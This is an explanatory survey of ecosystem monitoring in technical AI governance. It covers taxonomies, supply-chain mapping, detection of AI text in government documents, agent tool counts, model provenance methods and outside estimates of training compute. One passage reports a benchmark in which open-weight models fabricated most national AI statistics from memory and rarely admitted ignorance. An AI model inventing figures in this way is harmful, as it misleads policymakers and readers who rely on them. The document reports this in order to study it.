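# Ecosystem monitoring in technical AI governance

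## What the category covers and how others use the phrase

Ecosystem monitoring means collecting information about the actors, trends, risks and impacts of AI and providing it to those who govern the technology. Examples include estimating how much computing went into a new chatbot, keeping a public list of accidents involving AI, and working out which firms supply chips to which data centres. The phrase in this sense comes from *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024), which made it one of six parts of technical AI governance.

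Technical AI governance consists of technical analysis and tools that support the governance of AI. "Governance" here means the processes and structures through which people make, implement and enforce decisions about AI. "Technical" limits the field to what engineering, mathematics and the physical sciences can contribute. Reuel and colleagues see three uses for such work. It can help identify where governments need to step in, for example when progress in AI video generation suggests that deepfakes will improve. It can help officials judge which of several policies would work best. It can also make new policies possible, for example by giving auditors a reliable way to test a model from outside. Monitoring mostly serves the first two uses. The field excludes research that only makes AI systems safer or more capable, and research on governments' own use of AI.

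### Six capacities and four targets

In this taxonomy, a capacity is a kind of action useful for governance. Assessment means evaluating AI systems. Access means letting outsiders study systems, and information about them, without an unacceptable loss of privacy. Verification means checking developers' claims. Security means protecting models, data and chips from theft and tampering. Operationalization means turning laws and ethical principles into concrete technical requirements. Ecosystem monitoring means tracking how the development and use of AI are changing, and what effects this has.

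A target is the part of AI to which someone applies a capacity. The four targets are data, compute (the hardware and processing used to train and run AI systems), models and algorithms, and deployment (the use of systems in the world). Assessment applied to data includes finding copyrighted text in a training set, and verification applied to compute includes proving that a chip is in the country where its owner says it is.

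Assessment, access, verification and security each pair with every target in this way. Operationalization and ecosystem monitoring cut across all four targets. The problems listed under monitoring can't be fully understood by looking at one target alone. For example, the environmental impact of AI begins in the mines that supply chipmakers and continues through training and every user query. When a model reproduces a copyrighted picture, the fault may lie in its data, its design or the user's prompt.

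The paper offers 101 example research questions, and seven of them concern ecosystem monitoring. They fall into four problem areas.

- **Clarifying risks.** One question is how potential risks differ across domains. Lists of AI harms are plentiful. Detailed threat models, which trace how a given harm would come about and where policy could interrupt it, are scarcer, and Reuel and colleagues suggest borrowing causal mapping from ordinary risk management to build them. This area also includes better reporting of AI incidents, events that implicate an AI system in harm. (Definitions differ on whether near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, also count.)
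- **Predicting developments and impacts.** How can researchers extrapolate from the trends and properties of current systems to future ones? Existing work follows training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). It also follows algorithmic progress, improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. Reuel and colleagues would add other trends, such as patterns of use by industry, and checks on whether earlier extrapolations came true.
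- **Assessing environmental impacts.** What information about a system would anyone need to measure its footprint accurately? Electricity is the obvious part, but the source of the electricity matters a great deal, and so do cooling water and the refining of rare earths.
- **Mapping supply chains.** The AI supply chain is the network of organisations that provide chips, data, computing, models, money and applications to one another. The question here is which technical methods could produce an auditable log of every actor's contribution, from data collection to deployment. A court could use such a log to decide who is liable for a copyright infringement.

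### Where the edges run

In the taxonomy, ecosystem monitoring includes incident reporting but not verifying a chip's location, because that means checking someone else's claim. It also excludes classifying computing workloads, which falls under assessment and means using a data centre's records to tell whether a job is training an AI model, running one, or doing something unrelated. Both activities would still provide information for ecosystem monitoring. Reuel and colleagues give tracking compute trends as one reason to classify workloads, and in discussing supply chains they mention chip smuggling, which is largely a question of where chips are.

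Ecosystem monitoring is hardest to distinguish from assessment where impact is concerned. Estimating a system's impact before deployment appears under ecosystem monitoring, as a form of prediction, while evaluating downstream impacts appears under assessment. Timing does not separate the two, because Reuel and colleagues say that assessment should also catch problems before harm occurs. Nor does the difference between single systems and AI as a whole, because the impact problem listed under monitoring is about "a system", as is the question about environmental footprints. A team's forecast of how a new model would affect call-centre jobs could reasonably fit either category.

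Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that their capacities are neither mutually exclusive nor collectively exhaustive. In a talk, *An Overview of Technical AI Governance*, Bucknall (2025), one of the paper's two lead authors, listed ecosystem monitoring and incident reporting as separate remedies for policymakers' "information deficits", although the paper treats incident reporting as part of ecosystem monitoring. It seems safer to understand the category by its purpose, keeping policymakers informed about AI at large, than by a fixed list of contents.

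Some of this looseness comes from how the taxonomy was developed. The team first searched Google Scholar and SSRN, a repository of research papers, for titles and abstracts that combined "technical" with AI and governance or regulation, and found nothing. They searched again without the word "technical", compared what regulators wanted with what existing tools could do, and listed candidate capacities. A focus group of five experts critiqued the list, and the team added the four targets in response. The team then held interviews and more focus groups with over 30 researchers and practitioners. They also compared the result with earlier classifications of AI risks and governance problems, and found a place in the taxonomy for every major area that could have a technical side.

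That last comparison tests coverage, but it cannot show that the divisions between capacities are right, and Reuel and colleagues admit that they have no ground truth to test the taxonomy against. They also admit that it reflects the perspectives of the experts who made it, and that its technical focus leaves out matters such as effects on labour and international dynamics. The 30-odd participants are only a limited outside check, because they include the paper's 33 authors.

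Other researchers have nonetheless found the scheme usable. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) applies all six capacities to AI in foreign policy and argues that the field needs evaluation over time as well as static benchmark scores. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) uses only the ecosystem monitoring category, for a pilot study that looks for AI-written text in public documents as a sign of how far governments use AI. It describes ecosystem monitoring as underdeveloped. Reuel and colleagues were more positive in their policy brief, writing that such research "has already proven crucial" for policymakers. They had also placed government use of AI outside their scope, so the pilot goes slightly beyond the category as they defined it.

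### The Singapore Consensus and the European Commission

*The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a set of research priorities for AI safety that came out of a conference of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, gives a different list under almost the same name. It draws on the taxonomy of Reuel and colleagues, among other sources, and Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at MIT, worked on both documents. However, it treats "AI ecosystem monitoring" as a branch of control, which means watching a system after its developers have built it and intervening where necessary. Its rationale is that society needs means of overseeing the field comparable to those developers use to monitor their own systems.

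A second edition followed in July 2026. Its contributors had concluded from the growing number of misuse cases and malfunctions that prevention alone was not enough. They therefore gave societal resilience, which means preparing institutions for failures and misuse, its own part and moved ecosystem monitoring there. The topics listed under ecosystem monitoring also changed. In the lists, provenance means the traceable origin of a model or piece of content, and internal deployment means a developer's use of its own models inside the company, often before public release.

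| Topic | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Where ecosystem monitoring sits | Control | Societal resilience |
| Usage patterns | Included | Included |
| Data provenance | Included | Included |
| Model provenance | Included | Included |
| Compute and hardware | Included | Included, with cloud services |
| Users | Under monitoring of AI systems | Included |
| Internal deployments | Not listed | Included |
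| Authentication of AI agents | Included | Under infrastructure for agents |
| Incident reporting | Included, with logging | Under incident response |
| Developers' risk-management frameworks | Included | Not listed |
| Prediction | Under risk assessment | Under risk assessment |

The 2026 list shares little with the taxonomy's four problem areas, though both include usage patterns and the movement of chips. Reuel and colleagues count prediction and incident reporting as monitoring, but the Singapore scheme puts them in other categories. Conversely, the Singapore scheme treats checking whether a picture or text came from an AI system as data provenance, while Reuel and colleagues place it under verification.

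More fundamentally, most of the work that Reuel and colleagues describe produces knowledge about AI in general, such as a trend, a class of risk or a map, while much of the Singapore list is about identifying one particular user, model or file. Model provenance, for instance, helps researchers trace a harmful open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, back to its source. People who want to hide will try to evade methods like watermarking, whereas few have a reason to evade a count of published models. *The Singapore Consensus* compares such identification to fingerprinting, which remains useful even though criminals can evade it.

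The European Commission's *AI uptake* page uses another phrase, the "AI landscape", for a map of research and industrial ecosystems, investments and actors. The Commission tracks this landscape alongside the uptake of AI by sector. It has worked with the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, to estimate public and private investment in AI in each member state and to study uptake in agriculture, health, manufacturing and mobility (European Commission, 2026).

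### The older proposal and what changed

The idea that governments should monitor AI systematically is older than the phrase "ecosystem monitoring". In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) argued that AI kept surprising officials because they relied on ad hoc meetings of experts, whereas in other areas they had regular figures such as the inflation rate. The two authors, one at Cambridge and the other at the AI company Anthropic, distinguished measurement, which is gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, from monitoring, which is continuing that measurement over time.

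Whittlestone and Clark's main example was face recognition. In 2018, Gender Shades showed that commercial computer vision systems performed unevenly for people of different genders and skin types. A year later NIST, the American standards agency, tested more than a hundred face recognition systems and found significant demographic disparities. Each audit covered a single moment, and companies update such systems often. Whittlestone and Clark wanted continuous testing, which would also give companies a reason to fix disparities before the next results. Such tests would count as assessment in the later taxonomy, so the original proposal was broader than the category that came from it. The proposal also included tracking research papers and benchmarks, recording cases of harm, and finding out who controls talent, data and compute. Whittlestone and Clark predicted that without such a programme,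 governments would legislate in a hurry after each surprise, and private interests would fund measurement schemes that suited themselves.

Whittlestone and Clark's proposal assumed that the AI sector routinely produces usable data, and they expected governments to analyse what was commercially available without privileged access to companies' internal information. Two years later, that assumption looked optimistic. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023) used their definitions of measurement and monitoring but pointed to OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which left out the model's size, hardware, training compute and dataset construction. OpenAI cited competition and safety as reasons for the omissions.

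The institute, a British research body, sorted what the UK government might measure into five kinds:

- inputs, such as compute, data and energy;
- facts about a model and its data, such as who developed it and how many parameters it has;
- facts about the process, such as which tests and impact assessments the developer carried out;
- direct outputs and outcomes, from the number of users to documented accidents;
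- externalities, such as environmental damage and lost privacy.

It then reviewed seven existing monitors and found weaknesses in all of them. Annual surveys went out of date between issues. A database of incidents relied on news and user reports, which are more likely to cover conspicuous failures than small, pervasive ones. A catalogue of more than 500 models, kept by the research group Epoch, missed unreleased systems and used estimates to fill gaps in the published figures. Some monitors depended on volunteers or on small organisations that might not last. Even a publicly funded monitor, the European Commission's *AI Watch*, ran only from 2018 to 2022.

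The Ada Lovelace Institute thought a government could add compulsion by requiring developers to report compute and training data in a standard form, and cloud companies to collect documentation from customers who train models. The institute did not want everything published, since details of a powerful model might help criminals, and it thought sector regulators should collect part of the information because they understand the context. For sensitive material, it preferred that companies disclose voluntarily and in confidence, in return for regulatory guidance. If companies still held back, they would face a legal duty to disclose for systems above some threshold of risk, which might be an amount of compute or a particular capability in a high-risk domain.

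## Evidence gathered from public records

Some monitoring needs no cooperation from the people and companies it covers. News articles, government websites and software repositories contain a great deal of information about AI, and language models now let a small team sort through thousands of documents. But public records rarely contain exactly what a researcher wants to know. For example, a researcher studying who depends on whom may find only reports of deals, and one studying how people use a piece of software may find only download counts.

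### Who supplies whom

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses public documents to build a network of the organisations involved. Most links run from the organisation that provides something to the one that receives it, but partnerships run both ways.

The search started with 36 providers of large AI models, including OpenAI, Alibaba and Mistral. For each month since November 2022, a program searches Google for each name together with words such as "partnership" or "acquisition". Without the monthly windows, Google would favour the most popular and recent pages. The program keeps up to 15 results from each general search and up to five from each extra search of TechCrunch, VentureBeat and Yahoo Finance. It then downloads every page it can reach, which leaves out most paywalled ones.

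This yielded over 13,000 documents. A language model processes each document in two independent passes and lists the relationships it finds, with a one-sentence description and the supporting passage for each.

For example, TechCrunch reported on 25 September 2023 that Amazon had agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, starting with $1.25 billion for a minority stake. The language model extracted the two names, a summary of the deal and the relevant passage. It labelled the relationship as an investment by Amazon in Anthropic, with the status "established" (the alternatives include "proposed" and "ended"). The dataset also keeps the article's URL so that anyone can check the entry. The status describes the deal on the day of the article, and any later change would have to come from a later article.

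The unfiltered output contained 100,079 relationships and 15,406 different names. Cen and colleagues merged related names (DeepMind and Alphabet both became Google), removed individual people and deals that had ended, and dropped organisations that appeared fewer than three times. When several articles in one month reported the same kind of relationship between the same pair, they counted it once. That left 4,520 actors and 37,472 links.

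Google has the most established links (1,345), followed by Nvidia (1,163), Microsoft (1,031), OpenAI (981) and Anthropic (771). Cen and colleagues measure concentration among companies with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each company's share of all the relationships. One divided by the index gives the number of equally connected companies that would produce the same value. The index for computing hardware is 0.054, so the 740 companies in that part of the network are about as concentrated as 18 equally connected ones.

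| Part of the network | Companies | Share held by the top tenth | Equivalent number of equal companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| All company links | 3,677 | 80.0% | 51 |
| Computing hardware | 740 | 85.5% | 18 |
| Models | 1,204 | 84.6% | 28 |
| Data | 559 | 71.1% | 38 |

The search design explains some of this. Every search contained a name from the starting list, so other organisations could enter the network only through pages those searches found. All 15 of the best-connected actors were on that list. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC was not on it and is not in the top 15, yet it comes first when Cen and colleagues rank suppliers by how far upstream they are. The shares also count reported relationships and ignore their value. Cen and colleagues expect that weighting companies by revenue would show more concentration. They conclude that concentration is rising, because the top tenth's share has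 grown since late 2023. But the equivalent number of equal companies has also risen, which alone would suggest the opposite, so the trend is less clear than the overall inequality.

To find chokepoints, they used an algorithm that sorts the network into clusters of closely connected organisations. One cluster contains OpenAI, Microsoft, AMD and Oracle, and another contains DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. They then counted each organisation's partners outside its own cluster. Google leads overall with 574. In hardware, Nvidia leads with 165, followed by AMD with 48. These counts are at best a rough guide to fragility, because they don't show how easily the partners could find a replacement. TSMC has only 27 outside partners in hardware, but many of them would struggle to get their chips made elsewhere.

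The map may be more useful for following chains of deals than for ranking companies. For example, it connects Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in the Emirati company G42 to MGX, an investment firm that G42 helped found. MGX then invested in OpenAI, which has committed to buying another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft. Without the map, a reader would have to piece this circle together from several articles published years apart.

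### How far to trust the extraction

Cen and colleagues drew 50 relationships at random and compared five fields with the linked page: the article's title, both names, and the relationship's type and status. Forty-five were correct on all five, one had the wrong status, and the sources for the other four could no longer be checked. One error in 46 checkable cases is encouraging, but the sample is small. The check also did not cover the direction of the links, on which the upstream ranking depends, and it could not show how many relationships the search missed.

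Cen and colleagues' search of public records probably missed a lot. Confidential deals leave no public trace, and the searches ran in English with the location set to San Francisco. The team also chose not to use commercial databases such as PitchBook, so that anyone could verify the results. About 80% of the links rest on a single document. Even when many documents cover a link, they can disagree. Nvidia's investment relationship with OpenAI in February 2026 is described in 31 documents, but one reports a letter of intent for up to $100 billion and another a nearly finished deal for about $20 billion.

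The low error rate also depends on giving the language model a document to work from. *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (Hung, 2026) tested four models on national AI statistics from memory, such as the number of AI patents from a given country in a given year. Across 18 indicators and 35,880 answers, the models fabricated 71.8% of their answers. The most accurate model, Mistral Large 3, fabricated 61.2%. Less than 0.1% of the answers were admissions of ignorance. Fewer than 2% of the answers about training compute and model size were right.

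Hung counted any figure more than 10% away from the reference value as "fabricated", which is a strong word for a category that includes near misses as well as wild guesses. The reference values for compute came from Epoch's catalogue, which contains estimates, so some of the answers may have been less wrong than they looked. Even so, the answers were too unreliable to build a monitor on. The two studies used different models and tasks, and copying a company's name from a page is easier than recalling a statistic. But the gap between their results is large enough to suggest that monitors should give the model the source document and keep a link to it.

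### AI-written text in government documents

A map based on news coverage can show only reported events, and governments' everyday use of AI mostly goes unreported. US federal agencies must publish inventories of their AI uses, but the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies are exempt.

In *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, Atkinson and O'Bryan searched for AI-written text in 3,068 documents from six Chinese and four American sources, including regulators' notices, a military newspaper and news from research agencies. The documents date from 2021, before chatbots were widely available, and from 2024 to April 2026. They used Pangram, a commercial detector that divides each document into passages and gives the share it classifies as AI-generated, from 0 to 1.

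In 2021 the average was close to zero for every source, which suggests that the detector rarely misclassifies officials' own writing as machine-generated. By 2026 the average had reached 0.07 for the Chinese sources (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.12) and 0.05 for the American ones (0.01 to 0.11). Four of the ten sources showed a statistically significant signal.

This is decent evidence that people who write for these outlets now use AI, but not that China is ahead, because the two intervals overlap almost entirely. The intervals also account only for sampling error, not for the detector's mistakes. The 2021 baseline limits how common false alarms could be, but it doesn't show how much AI-written text the detector misses. If it misses more in one language than in the other, it could create a false gap between the countries or hide a real one. Independent evidence of Pangram's accuracy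 in Chinese is limited, and the company that makes the detector helped fund the study.

The sources also differ in genre, which further weakens the comparison. The highest American scores came from *Military Review* (0.10), a journal of essays by officers and defence researchers, and from the news pages of the defence research agency DARPA (0.08). White House science policy releases and AI-related notices in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, showed no signal. In China, one of the strongest scores came from the internet regulator (0.13), but its documents include commentary and news as well as rules. An apparent difference between governments could therefore reflect the types of document sampled, such as essays or legal notices. Some samples are also tiny, with only 13 DARPA articles and five White House releases for 2026.

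Atkinson and O'Bryan suggest repeating the test every month on a fixed set of sources, and treating a rise as a reason to look at procurement records or conduct interviews. This seems the right use for the test, because comparing a source with its own past removes most of the problems of language and genre. An office trying to hide its use of AI could still paraphrase the text until the detector missed it.

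### Tools for AI agents

Public records also show which tools developers build for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by operating other software. Many agents connect to that software through a common technical standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Developers publish small programs called MCP servers that give an agent one or more tools, such as one for sending an email or searching a database. For *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026), a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, collected 73,338 candidate servers from the code-sharing site GitHub and from Smithery, a catalogue of MCP servers. Stein verified 19,388 of them, and these verified servers offered 177,436 tools.

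A language model sorted the tools into those that only read information, those that analyse it, and "action" tools, which change something outside the agent. Fourteen people with advanced degrees each labelled 100 tools, and they agreed with the model 81% of the time. About two thirds of the tools were for software development and other IT work. Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads, largely because developers adopted tools that let an agent control a web browser or a whole computer.

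Downloads are an imperfect measure of use. The calculation assumes that each installation of a server means one use of every tool on it, but an agent might call an installed tool many times or never. Stein could match only 3,854 servers to download figures, and the data exclude companies' private tools. Stein warns that the figures may mostly reflect what developers are trying out.

Public records may work better as an early warning. An unofficial tool for Google Calendar appeared on GitHub in December 2024, four months before Anthropic added one to its chatbot and eight months before OpenAI did. As part of a trial with British financial authorities, Stein counted servers that can make payments and found 47 in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026. The count doesn't show how much money agents move, but it can help a regulator decide when to start asking companies for their usage data.

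This method could lose its value fairly quickly. A tool that controls a browser can be used to read the news or buy shares, and download records don't show which. Agents that write their own tools as needed would leave no public record of them. Agents already help developers write published tools. In February 2026, 62% of new servers showed signs of AI assistance, up from 6% in January 2025.

### The descent of open-weight models

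Researchers can examine open-weight models directly. Most of this work uses Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Users download a model, adapt it and upload the result. They may fine-tune it (train it further on new data), quantize it (store its numbers less precisely to save memory) or merge it with others.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, using the tags in which uploaders name a model's parent. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 descendants over five generations. Eighteen came directly from it, and only two of those had descendants of their own.

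In about 15% of some 320,000 parent-child pairs in the trees, the child model had a different licence from its parent, usually a more permissive one. Google's Gemma licence prohibits certain uses and requires anyone who passes on the model to pass on the terms as well. When descendants of Gemma models changed licence, they most often switched to Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain no such provisions. Child models also had less documentation, with descriptions about half as long as their parents' on average.

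Many model families are probably larger than their family trees show, because naming a parent model is optional and nobody verifies the answer. In *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026) collected records of 2.56 million models in February 2026 and could place only 685,139 of them, about 27%, in a network of descent. Popular models are better documented, but 54.3% of the most downloaded fifth still lack information about their parents, according to *TensorDex* (2026).

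Provenance methods compare the models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, instead of relying on the tags. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so a descendant still resembles its parent. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that samples weights from the same positions in two models. One of its measures is cosine similarity. For two lists of weights x and y, this is x·y / (|x||y|), which is 1 when the lists are proportional and close to 0 when they are unrelated. A quantized copy of one Mistral model scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

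The tool can also estimate how much each parent contributed to a merged model. A merged model is roughly a weighted average of its parents, so its sample y is close to α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + …, where x₁, x₂, … are the parents' samples and the proportions α add up to 1. The tool finds the proportions that fit best. For one merge with a published recipe, its estimates were within 0.011 of the true values.

In a test on 15 models, Bin Adil and Aamir identified the correct parent for all 13 that had one among the candidates, with no false matches. They took the true parentage from the developers' documentation. *Witness Overlap* (2026), which tests another method on 176 models, relies on what uploaders declare, so a wrong declaration could make a correct result look like an error. Neither test provides much evidence about how these methods perform when developers hide a model's origins. In 2025 an anonymous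 group reported a correlation of 0.927 between weight patterns in a Huawei model and one of Alibaba's, whereas unrelated models typically score between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied that it had derived its model from Alibaba's, and no neutral party could rerun the analysis.

Such methods are harder to apply to a whole platform. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) class provenance as ecosystem monitoring and estimate that charting Hugging Face with current methods would take millions of pairwise comparisons. Comparing weights also fails after distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on another model's outputs without copying its weights. Developers could instead build a watermark into a model before releasing it, but ordinary fine-tuning, quantizing or merging can make current watermarks undetectable. Casper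 and colleagues examined the technical reports of 16 widely used or frequently misused open-weight models and found no mention of provenance techniques, although some developers may use them without reporting it.

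## Outside estimates of compute, progress and energy use

Anyone can count the parameters of an open-weight model but not the compute used to train it, and several leading companies do not release their best models' weights. Researchers therefore estimate training compute from whatever evidence they can find, and do the same for the pace of algorithmic progress, the number of advanced chips in a country and the electricity that data centres use. Some of these estimates are accurate to within 25%, while others could be wrong by a factor of ten.

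### Two ways to estimate training compute

One formula uses the size of the model and the amount of data it learned from:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model processes. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter.

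Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that its largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula therefore gives 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute.

The other formula starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data. Meta reported about 30.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100 and a utilisation of 38% to 43%. At a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, this gives 4.2 to 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is 10% to 25% above the first estimate, which is close agreement for two nearly independent methods.

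Errors in compute estimates multiply when researchers have to guess the inputs. If the parameter count and the token count could each be off by a factor of two, the estimate could be four times too high or too low. The error can be larger in practice, because an estimator who doesn't know the number of tokens will often assume a fixed ratio r of tokens to parameters. The formula then becomes 6 × r × parameters², which squares any error in the parameter count.

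In a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), LessWrong commenter Vladimir Nesov revised an earlier guess that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The guess assumed 650 billion active parameters (those used to process any one token) and 120 training tokens per active parameter. After Anthropic released new information, Nesov lowered these figures to about 450 billion and 60, which cut the estimate by a factor of about four, to roughly 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

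The hardware estimate changed less, from about 50,000 H100s to 25,000, because Nesov now thinks Anthropic used a more precise number format, in which an H100 runs at half the speed.

### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high. According to backslashN, Anthropic later clarified that the 10²⁶ figure includes post-training, the reinforcement learning and other training that follows a model's initial training on text.

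This is a useful but imprecise test of outside estimates, because Kaplan gave a ceiling for "most" models and no figure for any particular one. If the ceiling applies to the Opus 4 models, Nesov's original guess was at least three times too high. Nesov suspects that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, are exceptions. Two days before the disclosure, EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) put leading frontier models at about 10²⁷ FLOP. That looks far too high for most Claude models but could be right for another company's models.

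People may guess high partly because they infer enormous training runs from company spending. Josh You found in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 70 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation. At $2 an hour, that would cost around $140 million, or 1.4% of that quarter's spending. A company's total budget also covers serving customers, running experiments and building new capacity, so it is weak evidence of the size of any one run.

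### How fast methods improve

Kaplan attributes much of the recent growth in capabilities to algorithmic progress. To measure this from outside, researchers need to separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute, which is difficult because methods have improved as compute has grown.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, began by putting models and tests on a single scale. No benchmark lasts long enough to compare a model from 2021 with one from 2025, since new models soon reach the top score. But many pairs of benchmarks share some models, so a statistical model can link them. It treats the score of a model on a benchmark as

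score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how quickly scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The team fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

They then related capability to training compute, F:

C = k ln F + b

Here k is the gain from more compute and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, Ho and colleagues used three generations of Meta's Llama models. Each generation contains models of several sizes that share a training recipe, so differences in capability within a generation should come from compute alone. The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. At constant capability, this lowers ln F by 0.297/0.168, or about 1.77, a year, so the compute needed falls by a factor of e^1.77, or about six,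 each year.

The estimates are very uncertain, with an overall range from 1 (no progress) to 50. The first two Llama generations give factors of about five and four, but Llama 3.1 gives about 20, and Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference. "Algorithmic" is a slightly narrow name for what they measured, since better training data would also raise b.

The method also assumes that an improvement raises efficiency by the same factor at every scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a new model design saves only 10% of compute at 10²⁰ FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵ FLOP. A single yearly rate would then overstate progress for small developers and understate it for large ones. Davidson wants AI companies to publish the data needed to measure how gains vary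 with scale.

Kaplan's disclosure also raises a problem for the calculation, which requires a value of F for each model, because many models have only an outside estimate. When F is too high, b comes out too low, because the calculation attributes too much of the model's capability to compute. If estimates were three times too high for the newest models but right for older ones, the calculation would miss a threefold improvement in methods. It would therefore probably understate progress if applied to 2026 models with the old estimates.

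### What this means for compute thresholds

SB 53, California's 2025 AI safety law, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Some very capable models may now fall below that threshold, as the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 (*Liberty Times*) noted in *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026). In June 2026, Anthropic suggested lowering the threshold for large developers to a tenth of its current level.

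That would help for a while. If compute requirements fall sixfold each year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ a year later. Progress at that rate would cancel a tenfold cut in about 15 months, or in seven months at the top of Ho and colleagues' range.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would burden smaller developers, who can less easily afford compliance. His argument relies partly on a figure of 10²⁷ FLOP for leading models, which would put the threshold a hundred times below the frontier. Most 2026 Claude models are less than ten times above the threshold, so it is closer to the frontier than Sacks suggests. But his objection still has some merit, because the threshold would also cover Llama 3.1, which newer models have long surpassed.

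Compute thresholds are also hard to enforce. A developer knows its own training compute, but a regulator who relies on outside estimates often can't tell whether a model exceeds the threshold. For example, Nesov's two estimates for the Opus 4 models fall on opposite sides of 10²⁶. A compute threshold is therefore mainly a rule that companies apply to themselves, unless the regulator can inspect their records.

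International agreements face a similar difficulty if they depend on monitoring large clusters of chips. One proposal, Plan A, would have developers share their algorithmic advances openly, on the assumption that governments could monitor every cluster large enough to use them. backslashN fears that smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. If Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, a model of that level would still take 10²⁶. Both inputs are guesses, so the exchange doesn't establish how long such an agreement would work.

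Some people at AI companies would prefer to track something other than compute. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wants governments to look more at what models can do and how far AI contributes to its own development. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Kaplan considers pretraining loss a good research tool but points out that it misses what the model learns during reinforcement learning.

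### Forecasts and how they turned out

Frontier models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year on Ho and colleagues' scale, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They extended this trend to October 2028, converted the result into working time, and projected that AI systems would by then be able to complete tasks that take a person about 17 weeks (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 30 weeks). This assumes that the drivers of past progress continue at the same rate. Progress would be slower if chips or money ran short, and faster if AI systems sped up research.

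Ho and colleagues also tested the method on past data. Using only data available at the start of September 2024, they extended the line by a year and compared it with what happened. The forecast was slightly too low. Every model that advanced the frontier after that point was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, and the earlier data contained no such models. The team deliberately chose a cutoff just before these models appeared, which made the test hard, but they designed the method after the outcome was known.

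Forecasts recorded in advance are better evidence. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked tournament participants whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Experienced forecasters with strong records gave it a 2.3% chance on average, and subject experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups underestimated AI, as the trend line did, though one question isn't enough to show that forecasters are generally bad at predicting AI progress.

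A monitor may do better to detect a change in the trend soon after it begins. The best score on a later version of Ho and colleagues' scale rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could detect when progress doubled in speed within two or three months if the data were reasonably clean. But their detector raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations in which nothing had changed. They recommend it only as a prompt for further investigation.

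### Counting chips and data centres

Large data centres are hard to hide. Epoch, which also keeps the model catalogue described earlier, tracks them with satellite images, building permits and company statements. The cooling equipment on a site's roof indicates roughly how much power the site can use, and therefore roughly how many chips it can hold. For instance, if each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, a one-gigawatt site can power about 700,000 chips.

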